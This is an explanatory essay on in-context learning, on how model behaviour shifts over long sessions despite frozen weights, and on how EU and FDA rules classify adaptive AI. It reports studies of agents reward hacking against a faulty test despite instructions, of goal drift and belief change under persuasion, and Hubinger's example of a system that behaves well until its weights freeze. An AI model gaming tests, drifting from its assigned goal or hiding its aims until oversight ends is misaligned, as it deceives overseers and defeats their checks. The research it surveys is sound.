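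*MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on hidden functions taken from beginners' programming exercises. A model saw between 4 and 2,048 input-output pairs, then had to give the output for a new input. Most models stopped improving by 256 examples, and even the best, OpenAI's o1-mini, got less than 70% right.

A flat curve at this level could mean that the model had identified the closest function it knew, or that it could not handle so much material. To investigate, Yan and colleagues compared prompts of equal length in which the extra examples were either new or repeats of the first 16. New examples generally helped more, so the models were using the additional information. Beyond 512 examples the advantage shrank, and Yan and colleagues concluded that the models had difficulty combining so many pieces of information.

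A lack of improvement with more examples is easier to explain when the task is familiar. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and science questions, mostly from tests it already did well on. Gemini did no better with 250 to 400 examples than with eight, which fits the identification account, and it made more mistakes in the format of its answers.

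*Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) found that, for translation into and out of languages with little written text, most of the gain came within the first 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples. Performance then levelled off or fell, although the models could accept a million tokens and should have had much more to learn about these languages.

Accuracy can fall as examples are added, even when every example is correct. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answered 76% of science questions correctly with 256 examples but 73% with 512. In Zou and colleagues' benchmark, many models got worse beyond about 16,000 tokens on tasks that did not depend on near matches. The best models handled classification well up to about 64,000 tokens. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that lengthening a prompt helped at first but eventually made accuracy lower than with no examples.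 The paper concludes that length alone can cause the drop.

Neither identification nor learning predicts this fall, because additional correct examples don't make the task less clear, and they give a learner more to work with. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) explains the fall by adding two kinds of error. Error from missing information decreases as the context grows, while error from processing the context imperfectly increases. Total error is lowest at the length where the two changes balance, and that length should be greater for stronger models.

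In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) reached a similar conclusion by comparing transformers with an ideal Bayesian learner in simplified settings. The transformers at first used examples about as efficiently as the ideal learner, but became much less efficient in long contexts, even where their accuracy was still rising.

The pattern also extends beyond text. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) found that errors in tasks such as solving mazes and estimating depth fell reliably as two current video models received more examples. But one of them, Seedance 2.5, tended to confuse the examples with one another when there were many.

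### Familiar words on an invented graph

Researchers can also look for learning in a model's activations as the context grows. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a long sequence of words by moving from each word to one of its neighbours on the grid, and gave the sequence to Llama-3.1-8B. The model had to predict a word that could come next. It could not have learned in training which words were neighbours.

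With enough context, the model gave most of its probability to valid neighbours. Park and colleagues averaged its activations for each word in an upper layer and plotted these averages along the two directions in which they varied most. At first the plot reflected the words' ordinary meanings, but later it looked like the grid. The total squared distance between neighbouring words reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They suggested that the model first inferred the grid's structure and then used it to make predictions.

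The old structure sometimes remained alongside the new one. When the researchers put the days of the week on a circle in a scrambled order, the usual order was still the strongest pattern in the activations, and the scrambled circle appeared in the next two directions. But the model's predictions followed the scrambled order once the context was long enough.

Arditi (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. The model could use induction heads to look up which words followed the current one earlier in the walk. It would need no knowledge of the grid, because consecutive words are always neighbours. Disabling the 32 attention heads that contributed most to this lookup reduced accuracy from about 90% to 40%, while disabling 32 random heads reduced it only to about 85%.

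The grid in the activations could be a by-product of this lookup. Some heads mix each word's vector with that of the preceding word, which is always a neighbour. Arditi took 16 random vectors, added to each the average of its neighbours, and got a grid in the same kind of plot. This explanation is incomplete, because these heads are active from the start of the text but the grid appears only much later.

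On either explanation, the model got the neighbouring pairs from its context, so it did more than identify a known task. Researchers dispute whether it formed a map or only a list of pairs. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that it did both. They mixed walks on a grid of words with walks on a ring of the same words, and found the two layouts in separate directions of the model's activations. They argue that copying alone would have blended the layouts.

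They also transferred activations from a run on one layout to a run on the other. This made the model favour neighbours from the first layout, including pairs that never occurred together in the second run's text. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the transferred activations could have carried copied answers. The first run had processed a walk of 1,400 words, which would almost certainly include every neighbouring pair on a grid with only 24 links.

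A map should also be useful for other tasks. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) had models process a walk and then gave them examples of a rule, such as matching each word with the word two steps below it. On the four-by-four grid, models with downloadable weights got about 40% right. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates instead, some got more than 75% right, so the rule was not the main difficulty. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which could reason at length before answering, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

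## What frozen weights guarantee in a long session

A language model can learn the layout of an invented grid, or a rule from hundreds of examples, without any change to its weights. But people often use "the weights are frozen" to mean that a system is not learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), for example, states that deployed models "learn nothing from their conversations with users". That is true of the parameter file, but someone who relies on the statement may take it as any of five assurances, and freezing the weights guarantees only one of them without further conditions.

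| Assurance | Do frozen weights guarantee it? | Further conditions | Effect of a growing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model file stays the same | Yes | None | None |
| A new session starts from the same state | No | The same instructions and software, and no notes or cached material from earlier sessions | None if the operator clears everything; otherwise more material can carry over |
| Training does not reinforce what the model does now | Only until the session ends | The developer does not train later versions on the session | Supplies more material for later training |
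| The model behaves late in a session as it did in tests | No | The tests used contexts of similar length and content | Takes the model further from the conditions of a short test |
| No search or optimisation takes place during use | No | Neither the layers nor the text the model writes carries out a search | Gives a search more data and more steps |

### The file, the fresh start and the next version

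An engineer can check that the model file is unchanged by comparing its digital fingerprint before and after a session. The check has to cover every parameter file the system loads. Transformer notes that Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers attach small trainable adapters to a frozen model. An adapter could therefore change while the base file still passed the check.

Whether a new session starts from the same state depends on what the software puts into the first prompt. Many assistants now save notes about a user and load them next time. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, argues that context and memory together can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Another post, *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, warns that an agent could store beliefs such as "LLM agents are a type of person", which could change its alignment (how well its conduct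 fits what its developers intended). Users also can't easily tell whether they are talking to the same model as yesterday because, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, companies disclose little about how often they update their models.

While the weights are frozen, rewards and penalties can't change them, so misbehaving without a penalty in one session doesn't make a model more likely to misbehave in the next. However, companies may train a new version on feedback from conversations, and consolidation can write a session's contents into the weights much sooner.

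### What a short test covers

Frozen weights fix how likely each reply is in every possible context, but testers can try only some contexts. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of its replies when the context is short and in 20% when it is very long. The weights determine both rates, but a test with short prompts will measure only the 1%. That result remains correct for short prompts, but it isn't evidence of how often the model breaks the rule in very long contexts.

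A model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer session, even if its behaviour doesn't change. A model that breaks a rule at random in one of every thousand replies, on average, has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in a thousand turns. This isn't learning, and a developer could estimate the risk from single replies. To show that the context itself changes behaviour, researchers have to find that the error rate per reply depends on what came before.

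Two studies of hostile conversations suggest that models behave less safely as a session gets longer. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that three models usually responded safely on the first turn but less and less often as the conversation continued. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) found that agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) behaved unsafely more often when the tests allowed more turns, and that failures rose further when the simulated user adapted to the agent's replies.

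OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience with a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company's existing tests missed several kinds of unwanted behaviour, and it paused internal use after seeing them in practice. One cause was that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and training them to remember better helped. So what looks like a change of aims late in a session may sometimes be forgetting. OpenAI concluded that tests should match the length of real use.

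### Changes in stated beliefs

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a task. In some tasks, another model argued with them or tried to persuade them over ten rounds, and the questions were about moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests. In others, the models read political writings of up to 80,000 words or did their own research, and the questions came from political surveys. The table gives the share of questions on which a model switched sides.

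| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

The models' actions changed too. The researchers measured this with tasks in which each available action implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant implies some support for veganism. After a debate, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its action in 40% of these tasks, more often than it changed its stated view. In the persuasion tests, stated beliefs mostly changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer.

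The debate and persuasion figures probably overstate how easily models change their minds, because Geng and colleagues chose risky requests on which one model had complied and the other had refused. Changing an answer after hearing an argument is also not always a fault, since a good reasoner sometimes changes their mind in a debate. The reading results are harder to defend on those grounds. When the researchers removed the 200 sentences most relevant to a survey topic from conservative texts, Grok 4 still switched its answers on 90% of the questions in that test. It apparently responded more to the general slant of the texts than to any argument about the topic.

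### Drift in long working sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied people's real sessions with coding agents, one with 9,643 steps. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded the copy, so the question could not affect the original. A model asked about its favourite programming language in a fresh chat might answer that it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it might answer "Python" and give reasons.

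A judge model scored such answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to an assistant's usual manner. The researchers compared each score with the score after meaningless filler of the same length, to separate the effect of content from the effect of length. For 17 of 23 models, the difference was at least 0.3 points. It appeared early and did not keep growing. Compaction, in which the software replaces a long context with a summary, had almost no effect on average over 169 cases. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner.

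The size of the effect is uncertain. The average difference across all 57 sessions was only 0.165 points, and five judge models disagreed even about its direction when they scored the answers. Drift also varies widely among the most recent models, from almost none in GPT-6 to more than a point in Claude Opus 5.

Unrelated sessions and shuffled ones changed the models' manner about as much as the real session did. This suggests that the models learned nothing specific from the real session, and that text of this kind brings out a manner they already had from training. That would fit the view that context selects among behaviours learned in training. It should not reassure someone who tested the model in a fresh chat, because the model's behaviour in the session still differs from what the test found.

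Other studies also find that drift has limits. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift levelled off in multi-turn conversations and that reminders of the goal reduced it. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues told models managing a simulated investment fund to maximise profit, while messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal.

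Two newer models, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, continued in the wrong direction when they took over a session in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, although both had resisted the same pressure when they started from the beginning. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal in all the variations. In this experiment, 30 steps of context did no harm when they recorded the model's own good behavior but often did when they recorded another model's bad behavior, so the content of the context can matter more than its length.

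### When a teammate's cheat succeeds

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) directly tested the effect of another agent's conduct. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with an error in one of its tests, so every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

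The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, all using released models with fixed weights. Most used gpt-5.6-luna. Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The table combines several experiments, so conditions are not exactly the same across rows.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
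| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| An empty team file, and a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the tests | 33% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a line stating that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The agents could have learned from the file both how to pass the faulty test and that cheating was acceptable. Changing only the label on the same code made a large difference, so the apparent permission mattered. But a third of the agents still cheated when a reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw, which suggests that seeing a method that worked was enough for some. When lone agents saw the cheating code with no label or author, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60.

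The effect lasted within a session, but clearing the context removed most of it. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty team file. When the same conversation continued, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

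The experiments show that how a model behaves alone can be a very poor guide to how it behaves in a team, even with the same weights and the same rule in its instructions. They don't show that every model will pick up cheating in this way. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

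This did not take a long session either. One accepted cheat raised the rate for gpt-4.1 from 9% to 86%, whereas many-shot prompts use hundreds of examples. So a developer could include the situation in a fairly short test, and Vaid recommends letting agents see the graded work of others during testing. Anticipating everything an agent might read over several days is much harder.

### Contexts that the model edits

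A context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once, might seem to limit how far a session can go. In practice, software usually makes room by compacting the context when the window fills up. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, gave this job to the model. They stored its context as a file that it could edit with ordinary computer commands, and the edited file became the context for the next turn. If $c_t$ is the context at turn *t* and *f* is the model's output, the difference is

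$$\underbrace{c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus f(c_t)}_{\text{ordinary model}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{c_{t+1} = f(c_t)}_{\text{Context Language Model}}$$

The symbol ⊕ means adding text at the end. An ordinary model can only extend its context, while a Context Language Model can delete or rewrite any part of it.

Existing models could do this without further training. Some runs lasted thousands of turns or up to 24 hours. In one, the model directed other agents and kept a table of their progress, which it edited 163 times while its context stayed between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. On a 24-hour task to speed up six connected pieces of software, the method achieved 65% more improvement than ordinary summaries with the same amount of computing.

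*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) reports similar gains with a different system. With a 32,000-token limit, GPT 6.1 scored 56% on a test of document research when it controlled its own context and 21% when the software did. Models differed widely in when they edited their contexts and how much they removed.

Such a session can run longer than any one context window, and its later context depends on what the model keeps or removes. If the model removes an instruction from the file, later replies may no longer follow it. Ordinary compaction carries a similar risk, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, identifies compaction as one cause of goal drift. Ding and colleagues found that compaction had little effect on a model's manner, but a summary that preserves a conversation's manner can still omit a rule.

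Shao and colleagues also improved the models' editing without changing their weights. In each round, the model attempted practice tasks, a second model (or the same one) proposed new written advice based on the results, and the system kept the advice that led to the best scores. This raised accuracy on new tasks by up to 35.9 points. The procedure reinforces what worked, as training does, but stores the result in a document. Frozen weights therefore don't guarantee that nothing a model does now will be reinforced, since its saved instructions can still change.

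### Search and optimisation during use

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition concerns how a system works inside, so good results alone don't make something an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in very well, but it doesn't search for ways to do so, although the person who designed it did.

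Training is an optimiser because it searches for parameters with a low loss. If the trained network also carries out a search, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective the mesa-objective. Developers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, so the two can differ.

The transformers that learned to take gradient steps on regression problems came from training designed to teach them to learn from examples. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, looked for the same thing in networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest sequences, each item $s_{t+1}$ was the previous item multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus noise in some cases. The proposed internal objective is the squared error of a guess Φ at that matrix, added up over the sequence so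 far:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{i+1} - \Phi s_i\rVert^2$$

For the numbers 1, 2, 4, the best multiplier Φ is 2, so the prediction is 8. For 81, 27, 9, Φ is one third and the prediction is 3. The researchers found that the first layers of the trained networks joined neighbouring items into pairs, and later layers applied a gradient-based method to the pairs to improve the prediction. Φ exists only in the network's short-term memory, so freezing the weights doesn't prevent this kind of optimisation.

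The gradient descent result applies to small networks and artificial sequences. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training makes a single layer of linear attention implement one step of gradient descent if the starting points of the sequences meet certain conditions. In models trained on ordinary text, the circuits researchers have traced look more like lookup than repeated error correction. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a forum post, also argues that two papers behind the idea that GPT models are accidental mesa-optimisers are unconvincing.

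However, search during use can happen outside the layers. A model can propose a solution in writing, test it with a tool, read the score and try again. Shao and colleagues gave a model up to 100 scored attempts at problems such as fitting circles into a square as tightly as possible. In one run, its context held a record of 86 attempts, the best score so far and a list of ideas it had not yet tried. Together, the model and its context were searching for a high-scoring solution, and the weights never changed. The assurance that no search takes place during use is therefore often false for current agents.

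### Fitting examples and having long-term goals

The objective above measures only how well Φ fits the numbers already in the context. It does not reward the network for influencing which numbers come next, keeping Φ after the session or avoiding retraining. A statistics program that fits a line also minimises an error, without having any plans. The word "optimiser" may sound dangerous because people associate it with an agent that pursues a goal in the world.

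*A Review of In-Context Learning Hypotheses for Automated AI Alignment Research* argues that if in-context learning approximates a learning algorithm, it matters which one, because some would be more alarming than others. *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a discussion of networks that learn which slot machine to play, includes the similar view that some learned searches are probably benign and others dangerous.

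In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, a robot with a long-term goal does better at that goal if it behaves as its developers want until its weights are frozen. The robot moves around a small grid five times. Its developers want it to reach corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B on as many of the five runs as possible. They can modify it after each of the first two runs, and its weights are fixed from then on. If it goes to B on the first run, they will correct it and it will go to A on every later run, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times.

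The robot has an objective that spans several runs, knows that poor results will lead to modification, and expects the threat of modification to end. A model needs none of these to fit examples in a prompt. The example also shows that freezing the weights preserves a long-term goal that training has already put there, and a system that understood this could take the freeze as the signal to act on that goal.

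Developers could avoid the problem by building systems that care only about the outcome of one short episode, such as a single reply. If the robot cared only about the current run, it would go straight to B on its first run, and its developers would notice. This design's safety depends partly on testing, because a system with no reason to hide a bad objective should reveal it when tested.

But a test on single replies covers only the contexts in the test. Over thousands of turns, each reply becomes part of the context for the next, and the model may also choose what to keep. A model could then behave differently late in a session without having hidden anything, because the text that changed its behaviour did not exist during the test. Its context can also supply a long-term goal that its training did not. A model trained to optimise only its next reply could still work towards a result 24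 hours away if its notes described that result and listed the next step.

A short episode therefore limits a system's concerns only if the session is also short, or if nothing from one episode shapes the next. If notes or a shared file connect the episodes, the test has to cover the whole sequence, including what happens after the system reads its own and other agents' earlier work.

### What the assurance is still good for

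Frozen weights allow checks that constantly changing weights would not. Developers and their critics can confirm that a model file exactly matches the one evaluators tested. Chan points out in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single static model. If an evaluator finds a dangerous ability in a frozen file, later users can't have removed it from that file, and if a problem appears in a long test, other researchers can repeat the test on the same parameters.

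Operators can also reset the system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an operator can delete a harmful document from a model's context, but nobody knows how to reliably remove harmful patterns from its weights. It also describes a hypothetical coding assistant that updates its weights as people use it. Many users who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less often with everyone. With a frozen model, one user's persistence can wear down refusals only in that user's session, unless software copies text from that session into others.

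If Steven Byrnes is right that real understanding has to be in the weights, freezing them also limits how far a model can develop beyond its training during a session. But that limit is on new understanding, which an agent doesn't need in order to copy a teammate's cheat.

Finally, operators can record everything that changes. For an ordinary session, the parameters, the text and the software settings are enough to reconstruct the model's state at any turn. Ding and colleagues relied on this when they copied sessions and questioned the copies. A second program can read the text as it grows, and OpenAI now uses one that assesses the whole course of a session and can pause it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a related change for the public, which it says helps the model respond when risk emerges over time.

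The visible text isn't always a complete record of what affects a model's replies. Shao and colleagues tested a way to save computing time by keeping the cached keys and values of later tokens after the model edits an earlier passage. As with other reused caches, deleted text can then keep affecting the replies, and a record of the current context would not show why. An operator who uses this method also has to save either the cache or every edit in order.

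Even a full record may not be enough to reproduce what happened, because an agent's behaviour also depends on random choices and on the computers and websites it was using. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents to test its new safeguards, it could not guarantee that the model would take the same unwanted action each time. Resetting a session clears the model's state but doesn't undo changes the agent has already made to other people's files.

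## How regulators separate locked systems from systems that keep learning

Some laws and official guidance treat AI products that keep learning after release differently, so a company may have to decide whether its product does. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of certain systems that continue to learn once they are on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguishes "locked" algorithms from "adaptive" ones. A model that retrains itself on new data clearly keeps learning under these rules, but it is less clear how they apply to a frozen model whose context grows.

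Suppose the staff of a hospital ward share an assistant with frozen weights, and its software keeps all the messages from a shift in one session. At 8 a.m. a nurse asks at what heart rate to call the doctor, and the assistant answers 110 beats per minute. At noon a senior nurse corrects the figure to 130. At 7 p.m. another nurse asks the same question in the same words, and the assistant answers 130. If the senior nurse was thinking of only one patient, the new answer could be dangerous for the others.

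Whether the assistant changed during the day depends on what counts as its input. If only the nurse's question counts, the assistant changed, because it gave two different answers to the same input. If everything in the context counts, the assistant received two different inputs and may not have changed.

### Adaptiveness in the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its definition of an AI system has applied since February 2025. Under this definition, an AI system works with some autonomy, infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. The hospital assistant is therefore an AI system whether or not it learns during the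 shift.

The Act explains adaptiveness in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law. The European Commission's *Recital 12* page gives the wording as "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use". The guidelines paraphrase this as allowing "the behaviour of the system" to change, and add that an adapted system may give different results for the same inputs. If only the question counts as input, the assistant's behaviour has clearly changed. It is harder to say whether the *system* has changed, because its weights and software are the same at 7 p.m. as they were at 8 a.m.

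Another passage in the guidelines supports a broad reading of adaptiveness. It describes the ability to learn automatically, discover new patterns or find relationships in data beyond the original training, and does not mention parameters. A model that infers a new labelling rule from examples in its prompt seems to fit this description well. The ward's assistant is a weaker example because the senior nurse simply told it the new figure.

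The guidelines do not discuss prompts or context as a form of adaptation, so they leave open whether in-context learning counts as one. They are also not binding, and the European Commission notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### EU duties for systems that continue to learn

The distinction matters more in practice for high-risk systems, a category that includes many AI systems in medical devices. Article 15 of the Act requires all high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust. Developers of those that continue to learn after release must also eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

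The ward's assistant could easily produce such a loop. Its answer of 130 stays in the context, where it may influence later answers. A nurse might also copy the figure into the next shift's notes, which the night staff might paste into a new session. If the context is input, this is the process Article 15 describes, but the special duty might not apply because the system has not continued to learn. The duty applies if the context is instead part of the system, because the assistant then arguably continues to learn. Either way, the developer must still meet the general requirements for accuracy and robustness.

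Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Broadly, this is a change that the developer did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the developer determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

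If the context is part of the system, the developer could use this rule by documenting that staff may set the threshold anywhere between 100 and 140. The noon correction would then be a predetermined change. A correction to 180 would fall outside the range and might count as a substantial modification if it affected the system's compliance. If the context is input, the correction doesn't change the system, so the first assessment would need to cover how the assistant handles corrections, which are part of its normal use.

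The Act gave the high-risk duties later starting dates than the definition, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them further.

### Locked and adaptive algorithms in US device regulation

The terms "locked" and "adaptive" come from a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. Until then, the AI software the FDA had authorised was typically locked, and changing the algorithm was likely to require a new review. In the paper, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate software that keeps learning, but did not set policy.

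The paper defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through "a defined learning process" in two stages. It first learns how to change, for example from new cases, and is then updated when the manufacturer or the software puts a new version into use. After the update, the same input may lead to a different output.

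If the question alone is the input, the ward's assistant is not locked, because the same question gets two different answers. It does not fit the description of an adaptive algorithm very well either, because although it takes in the correction, nobody releases a new version of it between noon and 7 p.m. But the FDA paper's examples of adaptation include adjusting to the local patient population and to a specific physician's preferences, and the senior nurse's correction serves a similar purpose.

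If the whole context counts as the input, the assistant could be locked, but only if its software always gives the same answer to the same text. Chatbots often choose their words partly at random. Under a literal reading of the definition, a frozen model that does this would not be locked, even if it had no memory of earlier questions.

A tester could tell the effect of the corrections from chance by asking the same question in many fresh sessions and in many copies of the ward's session. The results would not settle whether the law should treat the context as input.

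### Plans for future changes

The FDA's later guidance focuses on how manufacturers can change AI devices safely. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks.

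The FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to work faster, provided that accuracy stays above a set level. Retraining makes it 20% faster without making it less accurate, so the manufacturer does not need a new authorisation. Changing the dose of the drug used with the system would require one, because the plan does not cover that change.

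The FDA published a new edition of the guidance in August 2025. It still lets manufacturers make planned changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Like the earlier edition, it contains recommendations, and the plans are optional.

The 2024 edition applies to devices that manufacturers intend to modify over time. It covers manual and automatic "modifications to the AI model", and calls the automatic kind "continuous learning". If the AI model is its parameters, the senior nurse's correction does not modify the model and does not belong in a plan. The guidance somewhat supports this reading, since it discusses retraining at length and describes training data as data used to define a model's weights, connections and components. However, its list of definitions omits "AI model", and FDA authorises the whole device,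 including the software that stores the context.

If the context does count as part of what FDA authorised, the correction is an automatic change. It is also local, because the assistant on the next ward still answers 110. The FDA guidance allows for local changes to suit a particular clinical site or patient, but the manufacturer should explain which local conditions justify them and how often they will occur. For automatic changes, the guidance suggests boundaries or "guardrails".

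Testing would be the main difficulty. The guidance expects a manufacturer to test each change against criteria set beforehand and reject any change that fails. Nobody can run such a test between a correction and a question five minutes later. The manufacturer would have to test the whole permitted range of corrections before release and design the software to reject any correction outside that range. It would also need to test combinations, because a work shift may include dozens of corrections and one could affect how the model applies another.

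A plan only needs to cover changes that would otherwise require a new application, such as those that could significantly affect safety. Correcting the ward's telephone number probably would not require one, but a new threshold for calling the doctor might. If the context is treated as part of the device and there is no plan, a correction could therefore require an application to FDA in the middle of a shift. This is impractical enough to be a reason for treating corrections as input, or at least for agreeing on their limits in advance.

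### A broader use of "adaptive"

In November 2025, the FDA asked its advisers about chatbots that diagnose or treat mental illness. Its background document, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), describes generative AI, which produces text or images, as one example of "an adaptive algorithm". It also mentions devices with adaptive qualities, such as the potential to adjust continuously to local data and respond to user interactions.

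Taken literally, this would make the ward's assistant adaptive even though its weights are frozen. It is the closest any of these official texts comes to addressing adaptation within a conversation. But the document does not explain what makes generative AI adaptive. The reason could be that a chatbot responds to what its user writes, or that developers frequently replace the large models behind such products, which the document also mentions. It was written for discussion, not as guidance, so it is weak evidence of how FDA would classify a particular device.

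### Is the context input or part of the system?

The AI Act's definitions favour treating the context as input. The Act defines input data as data provided to a system, or acquired directly by it, on which it bases an output. The noon correction fits this definition well. It is not training data, which the Act defines as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters.

The best counterargument is that regulators assess a product, and the parameter file is only one part of it. The Commission's guidelines include memory, storage and software among the components of a machine-based system. The evening nurse supplied only a question, but the product had stored the correction, and its software included the correction in the model's input again. To that nurse, the product answers differently than it did in the morning.

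This argument may count too many systems as self-learning. A program for patient records also stores what staff type and displays different information by evening, but nobody would call it self-learning. One could reply that the records program only returns what someone entered, while the assistant can apply a correction to cases nobody mentioned. But then the legal answer depends on whether using the context this way is learning, and that varies between scientific definitions of learning.

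The design of the product also matters. The table compares three versions of the assistant.

| What happens to the corrections | If the context is input | If the context is part of the system |
|---|---|---|
| The software deletes them after each shift | The system never changes | The system changes during the shift, then returns to its original state |
| The software saves them and loads them in later shifts | The system never changes, although its inputs carry over | The system changes for as long as the software keeps them |
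| The manufacturer trains the weights on them every night | The system changes | The system changes |

In the second version, a mistaken threshold could affect patients for months without any change to the weights. If a regulator treated the context as input, this version would get the same legal classification as one that clears its context each evening, although the risks are quite different. The regulator could instead ask how long a correction lasts and how many patients it can affect, regardless of where the system stores it.

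In the United States, FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss automatic changes with its staff before they apply for authorisation. The maker of the ward's assistant could therefore ask how FDA would treat the saved corrections, without waiting for a general answer.
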